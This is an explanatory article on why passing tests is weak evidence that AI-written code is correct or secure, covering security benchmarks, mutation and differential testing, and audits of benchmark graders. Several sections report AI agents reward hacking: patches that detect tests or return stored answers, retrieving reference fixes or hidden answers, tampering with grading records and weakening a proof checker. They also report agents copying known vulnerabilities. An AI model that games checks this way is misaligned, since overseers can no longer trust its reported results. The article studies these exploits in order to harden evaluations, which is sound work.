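Cubic sent Cloudflare a fix, which led to further patches and a plan to review more than 365 directories of Next.js tests one by one. That audit should recover tests that Cloudflare left out, but not the caching rule, which had no test. PentesterLab suggests that anyone rewriting mature software also read the original's published vulnerabilities, work out how each was fixed, and turn them into tests for the new version. This would still miss precautions that came from unpublished incidents.

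In Cloudflare's announcement, Faulkner calls vinext experimental, says that it has not faced meaningful traffic, and advises caution in production. But the next paragraph offers the "extensive" test suite as reassurance, and the post later mentions that a customer was already running vinext in production on a beta version of the US government site CIO.gov. Readers could reasonably have taken 2,000 passing tests as a sign that the remaining risk was small. Pedhapati and Jaiswal never received a reply to their reports, though they saw the fixes appear in the public code. The project has continued, and *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* describes it as more than an AI experiment.

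### Functional tests and security tests

Most of vinext's tests were functional, meaning that they checked whether the program did what its users wanted when given inputs that ordinary users send. A security test also compares f(x) with s(x), the required behaviour, but x is an input that an attacker might choose, and the required behaviour is often a refusal.

The best evidence of how often functional tests miss security flaws, which a single framework can't show, comes from SusVibes, a benchmark led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built it from real security fixes in open-source Python projects. For each fix, they went back to the code just before it, removed the whole feature that contained the flaw, and had a model write an ordinary request for that feature with no mention of security. An agent then builds the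 feature, and the benchmark runs the result separately against the project's existing functional tests and the security tests that came with the fix.

The researchers kept a task only if three versions of the code behaved as expected:

- with the feature removed, the code fails both sets;
- with the original, flawed feature, it passes the functional tests and fails the security tests;
- with the fixed feature, it passes both.

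This left 186 tasks, with an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests each. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the functional tests. It passed them on 57.0% of tasks, and passed both the functional and security tests on 11.8%. So about 79% of its working solutions had a security flaw that the tests could detect.

In one example, the agent wrote a password check that always gave the right answer but took longer in some cases than in others. An attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames exist. The functional tests passed because they compared only the answers.

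Prompting the agent about security weaknesses helped only a little. When the researchers named the exact type of weakness at stake in each task, the share that passed both sets of tests rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they asked the agent to identify the likely weaknesses before starting, that share was 14.5%, but the share that passed the functional tests fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

Those models are now old, but Endor Labs, which sells security tools, has kept running a version of the benchmark on new ones. The first row below comes from Zhao and colleagues and the rest from Endor Labs. The last column is the share of working solutions that failed a security test.

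| Agent and model | Reported | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | original paper | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
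| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

In April, Compagna (2026) wrote in *Agent Security League* that agents were getting better at writing working code but not secure code. That was fair at the time, but by September the top security score had doubled. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) still calls progress slow, which seems a little harsh for five months. Progress has since paused, with the newest model level with the one before it in Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

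Endor Labs gives no credit for a solution if the agent looked up the official fix or remembered it from training. It removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because they were remembered. Those removals could account for the entire gap between the model's functional score and 100% on the 179 scored tasks, so the low score does not mean that Fable 5.2 writes worse code. When remembered fixes are counted, since a merge gate would accept them too, Fable 5.1 passed both sets on 41.3% of tasks.

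Looking up the fix distorted some earlier results far more. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to pass both sets of tests on 64% of tasks, but it had retrieved the known fix on 163 of 200. After Compagna discounted those runs, its score fell to 1.5%.

The security tests also have errors. Compagna found that 21 of the original 200 tasks had security tests that required the exact wording of an error message, so a secure solution with different wording failed. Endor Labs leaves these tasks out of its scores and uses them to detect copying, because an agent that produces the exact wording has probably copied it. Zhao and colleagues later checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that were too narrow.

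In a smaller study with similar results, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four models on 200 tasks from two other benchmarks. The security company Checkmarx funded the study. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that 83% to 95% of the solutions worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

The benchmark suggests that on security-sensitive code, passing a project's functional tests is weak evidence that a change is safe, which matters when those tests serve as a gate. None of these figures estimates how many ordinary changes contain a security hole, because the SusVibes tasks all involve features that somebody once got wrong, and most changes to most programs are much less security-sensitive.

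### The FFmpeg line that ran five million times

Running the same code many more times does not necessarily expose its flaws. Researchers have heavily fuzzed FFmpeg, a video-processing program that nearly every major video service relies on. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's statement, as reported by PiunikaWeb (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

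*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the flaw. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered pieces and uses one special number to mean "no piece here". If a frame has enough pieces, a real piece gets the special number, and the program writes data where it shouldn't. Ordinary videos have only a handful of pieces per frame. The mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. It was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would have struggled to do more than crash the program.

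Line coverage would count this line as covered after its first run, and the other 4,999,999 runs would not change that. The fuzzers would have noticed a crash, but they never produced a file that caused one. If the five million runs had used independent random files, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one file in 1.7 million triggers the flaw. That is reassuring about accidents, but it offers no protection from an attacker, who can read the code and build a file that triggers the flaw.

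### Whether people would have done better

Humans wrote the FFmpeg flaw, and human reviewers missed it for years. Pedhapati and Jaiswal write that first versions written by humans are "just as fragile", and that in their audits the first version is almost always an easy target. PentesterLab describes a small, human-written tool for reading web addresses, meant as a simpler alternative to older ones. It accumulated six published vulnerabilities in under two years, most of them from odd addresses that the older tools already handled. Mature code can be vulnerable too. In May 2026, Cloudflare told customers in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) to update because of flaws in Next.js, including cache poisoning and ways around its request checks. Hacktron had found both classes of flaw in vinext.

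The SusVibes results don't show that agents do better than human programmers. The best agents pass both sets of tests on 37% of tasks, and the original human versions pass on none, but the researchers chose the tasks because the human versions had failed, so the human score was bound to be zero. A fair comparison would give the same requests to programmers who had never seen the projects, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor Endor Labs did that. No one has had a human team rebuild Next.js against the same tests either.

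The reply is probably right that AI authorship did not cause vinext's flaws, but it does less to defend the way Cloudflare accepted the code. The functional tests would have passed the same flaws from a human author, and the original human versions in SusVibes did pass their own functional tests. AI did change the pace. Next.js acquired its caching precaution through years of incidents on live sites, while vinext had a production customer before it was a week old. AI also sped up the search for flaws, since Hacktron's scan took one night and Cloudflare began patching within days. A faster search helps only if the first people to look report what they find.

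Agents may also spread a flaw once it is in the code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) compared agents working beside secure and insecure code. On 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to write code critical to memory safety, the average gap between the two settings reached 35.4%. On 96 tasks that involved building a new web application next to existing ones, insecure neighbouring code cut the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4%. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project, and in 69.9% they recognised the vulnerability they had introduced. Asking them to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. A flaw that gets past the tests once can therefore be copied into later changes, which will face the same tests.

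## How to find what a suite does not check

Cloudflare learned about many of vinext's security gaps from outsiders. A team can look for gaps itself before using a suite to decide what to merge. The easiest way is to measure coverage, which takes a single run of the suite. Mutation testing takes a run for each deliberate error. Differential testing needs a second version of the program that the team trusts, and someone to judge the differences. Having a model attack the suite takes the most work, mainly because a patch that passes the tests may be correct, so someone has to check it.

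### Coverage

Code that no test runs is an obvious gap. It is less clear whether a suite with higher coverage catches more faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 small suites by drawing tests at random from each program's own suite, then measured each small suite's coverage and the share of planted errors it caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more errors, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures put the suites in the same order. But larger suites naturally do better on both measures.

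Among suites of equal size, the correlation was usually moderate, but it was usually low when the researchers counted only errors in code that a suite ran. That count is the fairer test of whether a suite checks what it executes. For Joda Time, a library that handles dates, restricting the count this way lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to about zero. Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office documents, was at the other extreme, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.85 for the count of all errors. Stricter kinds of coverage gave almost the same results as counting statements.

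Inozemtseva and Holmes also describe a study by Gopinath and colleagues, who measured about 200 suites from different open-source projects and found that those with higher coverage caught more errors. Both results can be true. A project with 90% coverage probably has more careful testers than one with 30%, but writing tests to raise coverage wouldn't necessarily help either project catch more faults.

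Models now write many of the tests, and they reach high coverage easily. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites had close to 100% line coverage, but the share of planted errors they caught varied widely. The correlation between the two was 0.11, and suites with more tests caught a somewhat smaller share. When coverage is near 100%, it no longer separates good suites from bad ones. The low correlation doesn't make coverage worthless, because a measure that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything.

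*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Models whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more planted errors, with a correlation of 0.82, so coverage can help in choosing a model. But among suites from the same model, the correlation was mostly below 0.2. When the models were given the buggy version of a method, coverage no longer reliably indicated whether their tests exposed the bug. A model that reads faulty code can easily record the fault as the expected result. Agents that write a feature and its tests together, as Claude did for vinext, run much the same risk.

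Coverage is perhaps most useful for code that nobody in the project wrote. Many projects use a service such as Dependabot to propose library updates, and rely on their tests to show whether an update breaks anything. Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, studied how well tests catch problems with such updates in 521 Java projects with well-maintained tests. In the median project, the tests exercised 58% of the calls to libraries the project used directly, and about 20% of the calls to libraries that those libraries used in turn.

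The researchers then planted simple faults in library functions, one at a time, to create 1.1 million fake updates for 262 of the projects. They planted faults only in functions that the tests called, yet on average the tests caught only 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. These figures overstate how many faults the tests would catch across whole libraries, because tests can't catch a fault in a function they never run.

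Hejderup and Gousios compared the tests with a tool that never runs the program. It lists the library functions that an update changes and checks whether the project can reach any of them. The tool flagged 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in indirect ones. On 22 real updates, the tests passed on three of the four unsafe ones. The tool flagged all four, but it also flagged seven of the 15 safe ones. That is too many false alarms for an automatic gate, though it might be acceptable for deciding which updates a person should read.

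### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how many deliberate errors a test suite detects. A tool makes one small change to a copy of the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the suite. The altered copy is called a mutant, and the suite detects it if at least one test fails.

- mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that are not equivalent to the original

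The billing function that charges 2% on amounts above 100 had 100% coverage from two tests, on amounts of 50 and 200. The table shows the fee that each of four mutants charges on four amounts.

| Version | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | Do the tests at 50 and 200 catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fee | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Fee starts at exactly 100 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | no |
| Always 4 above 100 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | no |
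| 3% instead of 2% | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | yes |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The score is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Each mutant that gets through also points to a missing test. With new tests at 100 and 300, the suite catches all four mutants and scores 100%.

A version whose fee starts at 120 still passes all four tests, so a full score means only that the suite catches the errors the tool introduced. If the tool had also raised the threshold by 1, the team would have needed a test at about 101, and that test would also catch the version that starts at 120.

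Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. If the shop bills only in whole amounts, changing "above 100" to "101 or more" doesn't affect any fee. No test can catch such a mutant, so the score leaves it out. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so somebody has to inspect the mutants that survive the tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes avoided this inspection by assuming that any mutant the project's full suite missed was equivalent, which removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI. That assumption is reasonable for comparing parts of a suite with the whole, but useless for auditing the whole suite, which would score 100% by definition.

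Large programs also produce many mutants. Apache POI had 27,565, so running a one-minute suite on each would take 19 days on one machine. Tools save much of that time by running only the tests that execute the altered line.

Real faults would be a better yardstick than invented ones, but usually nobody knows all the faults in a program, as *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) points out. Mutants are a particularly poor substitute for omissions. Vinext lacked a caching precaution, so no mutant could have removed it. Mutation testing also assumes that the current program passes its tests, so it can't reveal a bug that is already there.

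Mutants can be larger and more like the mistakes agents make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated plausible but wrong fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and used them, together with a search for untested code, to write stricter tests. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Many of the original suites evidently missed errors in agents' patches. Some of the rejections may be unfair, though, because a new test can check for behavior that the official fix happens to have but the task didn't require.

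### Comparing a change with a reference

Differential testing runs the changed program and a version the team trusts on the same inputs, looking for any input where their results differ. Nobody has to work out the expected results in advance, so it is easy to try many inputs.

A trusted version can be hard to get. Benchmarks and training tasks usually include one, the reference fix, which is the accepted solution to the task. For a library update, developers can compare the new version with the old one. Cloudflare had an unusually good reference for vinext in Next.js. Sending both frameworks the same requests from two logged-in users might have revealed the shared cache, even though no Next.js test covered it. A new feature in an ordinary project often has no trusted version to compare with.

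A difference is not necessarily an error. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe the problem with three nested sets:

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

A wrong change passes the suite when it breaks behaviour that the task requires but the tests do not check. The reference solution may also have incidental behaviour that the task does not require, such as the exact wording of an error message. A change that differs from the reference only in such behaviour is not wrong.

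An example from Yao and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a solution that differs from the reference is wrong. A monitoring program had to report that a site had recovered after a set number of successful checks, in this case two. The reference resets its counter before writing the report, so it reports a count of 0. All seven passing solutions that the researchers examined reported 2. Both are sensible, and the task description doesn't settle which is right. Yao and colleagues add that with PatchDiff, an earlier tool for comparing agents' patches with the reference, human reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as incorrect and could not judge most of the others.

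The nesting is also an assumption. If the reference omits something the task requires, comparing a change with the reference will not reveal the same omission in the change, and may lead to a correct change being counted as wrong.

Yao and colleagues built a system, TestJack, that tries to keep only the differences that matter. For each solution that passed a benchmark's tests:

1. An AI agent sets up the project with the solution, with the reference, and with neither. The last copy reveals which tests pass without any fix and therefore say nothing about the solution.
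2. The agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the tests cover.
3. It looks for weak spots, using coverage to find new code that no test runs and mutation testing to find code that the tests run but barely check. It also looks for stored answers.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the reference passes and the solution fails.
5. A second agent compares each new test with the task description and rejects it if it demands something the task didn't ask for.

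One surviving test is enough to refute a solution. TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) across five benchmarks, which would lower the share of attempts that succeed from 50.6% to 33.2%. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks whose authors wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. (It was 53.6% on a fifth benchmark, but that figure covers only 28 solutions to two tasks.)

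One task asked an agent to make the music server Navidrome store the locations of album artwork in its database. The agent added the field to the program but never created the database column to hold it. The official test checked only one of the six required behaviours, that a scan of the music folder collected the image names. Navidrome's existing tests would have caught the missing column, but the benchmark didn't run them.

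In another task, the agent had to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, report how many of a reader's notes it could not move between records because they conflicted with existing notes. The official test had one conflict, and the agent's code always reported one failure. This is the same kind of fault as the flat fee of 4. Yao and colleagues classify it as reward hacking but make no claim about intent, partly because the task description contained the phrase "one failure".

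A full audit is expensive. It cost roughly $9 in model fees per solution on the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, judging by the savings they report. The cheaper version writes some tests from the task alone, audits up to three randomly chosen solutions per task, and runs any test that refutes one of them on all the task's other solutions. It found 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. Tests written from the task alone found only 13.4%. So a team that wants to know what its suite misses should probably examine some changes that have passed it, because it is hard to guess in advance where agents will go wrong.

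### Asking a model to pass without doing the task

A more direct way to test a gate is to attack it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) told models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem.

Rajan took the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and dropped one whose reference fix did not work in the test setup. For each remaining task, Rajan gave the attacking model the problem report, the failing tests that a fix had to make pass, and up to 30 lines of the reference fix, with an instruction not to use that fix as the exploit. The model could propose three patches, and Rajan ran those for which it reported enough confidence.

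A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference. Rajan first compared the text of each passing patch with the reference and removed copies. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marked the inputs that the problem report mentioned. Rajan ran this program twice on the reference, discarded any input whose result differed between the two runs, and then ran the program on each patch. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference.

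| Attacker | Some patch passed | Hackable | Hackable on an input the report states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown no part of the reference | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The tests were the same in every row, so the hackability rate depends as much on the attacker as on the suite. It also depends on the number of attempts. When Sonnet 5.5 was shown part of the reference fix, 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) were hackable in at least one of three runs. The last row is the most relevant to ordinary merging or training, because an agent normally can't see the reference fix. The higher rates are more useful to someone who has the reference fix and wants to find as many gaps as possible.

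Comparing passing patches with the reference removed many false positives. Sonnet 4 got patches through on 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were the correct fix, which reduced the rate from 28.6% to 22.4%. Sonnet 5.5 had been told to cheat, but when it saw no part of the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it, compared with 6 of 141 when it saw the excerpt. Rajan suggests that when a fix is small, the shortest passing patch is often the fix itself, although the model may also have remembered some official fixes from training.

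The stricter column matters because a patch can differ from the reference and still be acceptable. Rajan also read all of Sonnet 4's passing patches. Eight of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had an exploit that was clearly a hack, such as code that detected the test calling it or returned a stored answer. The others were borderline, for example a patch that fixed the reported case but behaved differently in a neighbouring one. Nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches. The tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so these rates are not good estimates for SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

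Extensive human repair does not necessarily remove the gaps. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2 and repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks with Sonnet 5.5, once showing the model only what an agent would see and once also showing it the tests. This time, an exploit counted only if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed. By that rule, 23 tasks were hackable, and another 35 had a passing patch that Rajan could not classify. One exploit was a security option that rejected only the two inputs in the tests. In the same kind of attack on DeepSWE 1.1, 9 of 112 tasks were hackable, and the rates on benchmarks of terminal work were lower still.

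A failed attack doesn't prove that a suite is sound. Rajan found this with scientific tasks that ask for results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. An agent with an hour per task, and instructions to try several kinds of attack, passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then used "grader mutation", which applies mutation testing to the answers instead of the program. Rajan spoiled correct outputs for 40 tasks in 780 known ways, such as rescaling them, adding noise or deleting values, and submitted them for grading.

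The graders for 35 tasks rejected everything that was clearly wrong. Four others accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond the task's stated precision, and one accepted a table with essential values missing because it checked only the number of rows and one column's minimum. No attack had succeeded on any of these five tasks. An attacking model looks for an easy way to pass, while grader mutation also finds tolerances that are too loose and fields that the grader never reads. Grader mutation needs no language model, so it would be sensible to try it first on any gate that checks numerical results.

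### What a suite permits and what agents submit

The number of hackable tasks says little about how many agents cheat, or how often an honest solution happens to fall into a gap.

Rajan analyzed the public results of 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks that human raters had judged equally difficult. This gap alone is not strong evidence of wrong passes. The hackable tasks are largely the ones that a model can pass at all, since Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28 of the 32 tasks on which it got any patch through. Compared with random sets of passable tasks, the hackable tasks from a single run did not have clearly higher pass rates (p = 0.09), but those from three runs combined did (p = 0.014). Weak tests therefore probably do raise pass rates, but only modestly.

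Checking the patches themselves is more informative. SWE-smith is a public collection whose developers trained a coding model on 5,016 recorded agent runs, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of those patches with the official fix, leaving out those whose text was identical to it. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the problem report described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences on described inputs and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong. Many of the other differences were harmless changes in ordering or formatting, and in 15 cases the agent had followed the report more closely than the official fix did.

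A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first verdicts. Both models judged 56 patches wrong (6.4%), and at least one judged 92 wrong (10.5%). Serious faults included a patch that recognised the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a table, and another that removed security checks from a login service. A later pass over the rest of the collection brought the total to 324 wrong fixes. In R2E-Gym, a similar collection, 5.4% of 485 patches were wrong, as were 2.3% of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Two of the nine wrong fixes in the NVIDIA data came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work from the same official change, so an agent could ignore the reported problem and still get the full reward.

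It is unclear how much a few per cent of wrong examples harms a model trained on them. Rajan makes no claim about this, and cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out tests.

Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches from five of the best models on the DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. The table shows how much the result depends on how differences are handled once they are found.

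| Passing patches | Number checked | Differed on a stated requirement | Confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard | 1,344 | 40.3% | 0.9% |

TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing solutions on DeepSWE, nearly fifty times Rajan's rate. Part of the gap arises because Yao and colleagues used version 1.0 of the benchmark and mostly older models, while Rajan used version 1.1 and left out tasks that somebody had already fixed. TestJack also searches more thoroughly, with up to three rounds of writing and checking tests for each solution.

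Most of the gap probably comes from the rules for confirming a fault. TestJack's reviewer decides whether a test is fair. If the task requires what the test checks and the reference solution passes it, a single failure refutes a solution, however minor the failure. Rajan confirms a patch as wrong only if it differs from the reference on a stated requirement, two models independently judge it wrong, and a stricter model review then agrees. Of the 542 patches that differed, both models judged 47 wrong. The stricter review confirmed 12 of these, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided, which Rajan did not count.

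Before that filtering, Rajan's figure was 40.3%, close to TestJack's 43.5%. This suggests that the two methods find similar numbers of departures from the reference and differ mainly in which ones they count as faults, but the match may be a coincidence because the patches and versions were different.

Both final figures are open to doubt. Yao and colleagues found that the descriptions of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks left at least one tested requirement ambiguous. Their cheaper audit refuted 64.0% of the same solutions, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those refutations, so TestJack's verdicts depend on how it is run. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound. Rajan ran the tests written for the 12 confirmed faults on all 437 passing patches for the eight tasks involved, and the tests rejected 31, including 19 that no one had reviewed.

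The two benchmarks also differ in whether attacks or ordinary submissions expose more gaps. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% of Rajan's sample, but TestJack refuted only 7.6% of the passing solutions from an ordinary agent. On DeepSWE, Sonnet 5.5 could hack only 8.0% of tasks, but TestJack refuted 43.5% of solutions. A likely explanation is that DeepSWE's tests are thorough enough to make cheating hard, but its tasks have so many requirements that an honest solution easily misses one. The attack rate therefore matters more to a team worried about shortcuts in training, and the requirements missed by passing changes matter more to a team merging large features from well-behaved agents.

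No person labelled the DeepSWE patches in Rajan's audit, and TestJack's refutations also depend on a model's interpretation of the task. A few programmers reading a random sample of the 542 differing patches would probably do more to establish the true rate than another automated audit.

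## What the agent may change and what it may see

Mutation testing, comparison with a reference and deliberate attacks are all ways to find behaviour that the tests miss. They rely on the recorded result being the one the tests produced. If an agent can alter the record, it can pass without exploiting a coverage gap. It also hardly needs to solve the task if it can read the answers. So anyone who runs a gate has to decide what the agent can write to and what it can read.

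### When a change can reach its own grader

The verifier consists of the tests, the program that runs them and the code that records the score. A pass is evidence only if the change under test cannot influence the tests' comparisons or the record of their results. If the submitted code can write "pass" into the record, adding more tests does not help, because the code can overwrite their results too. GenProg's repairs to PHP came close to doing this.

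SWE-bench has a more serious version of the problem. Wang and colleagues explain that it applies the agent's patch and runs the tests in the same container (a sealed environment for running software), then accepts the tests' output as the result. It restores the official test files before the run, but not everything else that can affect it. A patch can therefore pass almost any task without fixing the bug. Stricter tests like those of SWE-ABS would not help if they ran in the same container.

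Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. They then audited ten popular benchmarks. The last column of the table counts the benchmarks where each flaw made the main exploit possible. Four benchmarks appear in two rows.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. | 4 |
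| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, on its own machine or online. | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs something the agent submitted as if it were part of the grader. | 2 |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions that sway a language model acting as judge. | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for a word or number that a wrong answer can also contain. | 1 |
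| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task itself. | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written. | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights. | 0 |

Weak string matching and logic gaps are faults in the tests. Shipped answers are a problem because the agent can read them, whether or not it can change them. Most of the other flaws give the agent some influence over its own grade.

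The audit used BenchJack, a tool that guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent maps how the benchmark grades its tasks, looks for the eight kinds of flaw, and then builds and tests an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only what a model could see and do in a normal run. BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten benchmarks, its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, which mixes very different kinds of task, they scored below 90%.

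Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were relatively few but tended to expose all the tasks at once, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how exposed a benchmark is. Rajan's attacks on SWE-bench Verified required a separate gap in the tests for each task. The near-perfect scores show what these verifiers would accept, but they are not evidence that models earned their published scores this way.

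Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. Six concern isolation, such as whether the grading code runs outside the agent's container. Others cover how the grader handles submitted data, how it scores answers and what the agent has permission to do. One of the easiest checks is to submit an empty answer to every task, since any task where it earns points has a flaw. They suggest reviewing a grader's code by asking of each input, "what if the agent controlled this?"

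A coding agent then patched the benchmarks, and BenchJack attacked them again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack usually found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair on those four, the share was under 10% on each and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

Wang and colleagues chose the four benchmarks because they had already responded well to patching, so patching would probably work less well on others. The result also depends on a single attacker, since BenchJack was used both to find the exploits and to check whether any remained. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the tasks were still highly exploitable after patching. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as design choices that need to be undone rather than patched.

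A tool that works from a fixed list can also miss whatever is not on it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested BenchJack on tasks where agents had already cheated and human reviewers had traced how. The paper's own tool, also called BenchShield, traces how an agent's influence could travel through the grading process. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchJack recovered 23% of the complete exploit routes and BenchShield recovered 77%. On ClawsBench, where one flaw recurs throughout, BenchJack recovered 94% and BenchShield 100%. The comparison probably favours BenchShield somewhat, because the researchers translated BenchJack's findings into BenchShield's categories and ran BenchJack without the stage that builds exploits.

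### Grading in a separate environment

The usual remedy is to run the agent and the tests in separate environments. When the agent finishes, the system copies only the necessary outputs into a fresh environment, which holds the tests and produces the score. The list of outputs has to be short. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) points out that an overly broad list can let tampered files through.

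Recent systems differ in how much they protect grading from the agent. *Claw-Eval* (2026) adds the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has stopped, but it still grades in the container where the agent worked. *sudo L7* (2026) also stops any process the agent left running, and takes the grade directly from the grader rather than from a file the agent could have changed. The grading system in *FrogNano* (2026) discards the agent's edits to the test files used for grading and applies the official versions, so an agent that tries to cheat by editing those files gains nothing.

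Software is harder to isolate than a written answer because the grader has to run it. Moving the tests to a clean machine achieves little if the submitted program then runs in the same process as the code that scores it. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) therefore isolates the submitted code inside the grader, running it with almost no privileges in a compartment where it cannot read the hidden test cases or the scoring program. Each test case has its own process, which can return only an answer, so nothing the code prints can be mistaken for a test result.

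Zheng and colleagues estimated what each safeguard would achieve alone by checking whether it would have blocked the agent's route in 419 recorded exploits on 178 tasks. A separate grading environment would have closed the known routes on 82% to 95% of the exposed tasks, depending on whether the agent had read hidden material, changed something the grader trusted, passed files across the boundary or faked the source of the score.

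Hiding the grader's files gave most of the same protection against reading. Making the task files read-only closed about a third of the tampering routes, and running the agent without administrator rights closed roughly half of both the reading and tampering routes. Blocking the network closed only 2%, because nearly all of these exploits were local.

The estimates assume that an agent gives up when its way of cheating is blocked. It might look for another, so the real reduction in cheating could be smaller. Isolation also did not fix tests that check too little or graders that treat a missing or broken result as a pass. GitHub's rules similarly accept a required check with the status "skipped".

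Two runs on Terminal-Bench 3 earned full marks even though the grader was isolated. In a theorem-proving task, the agent submitted a file with a setting that weakened the proof checker. In a task to match telecom records, the agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public copy of the benchmark.

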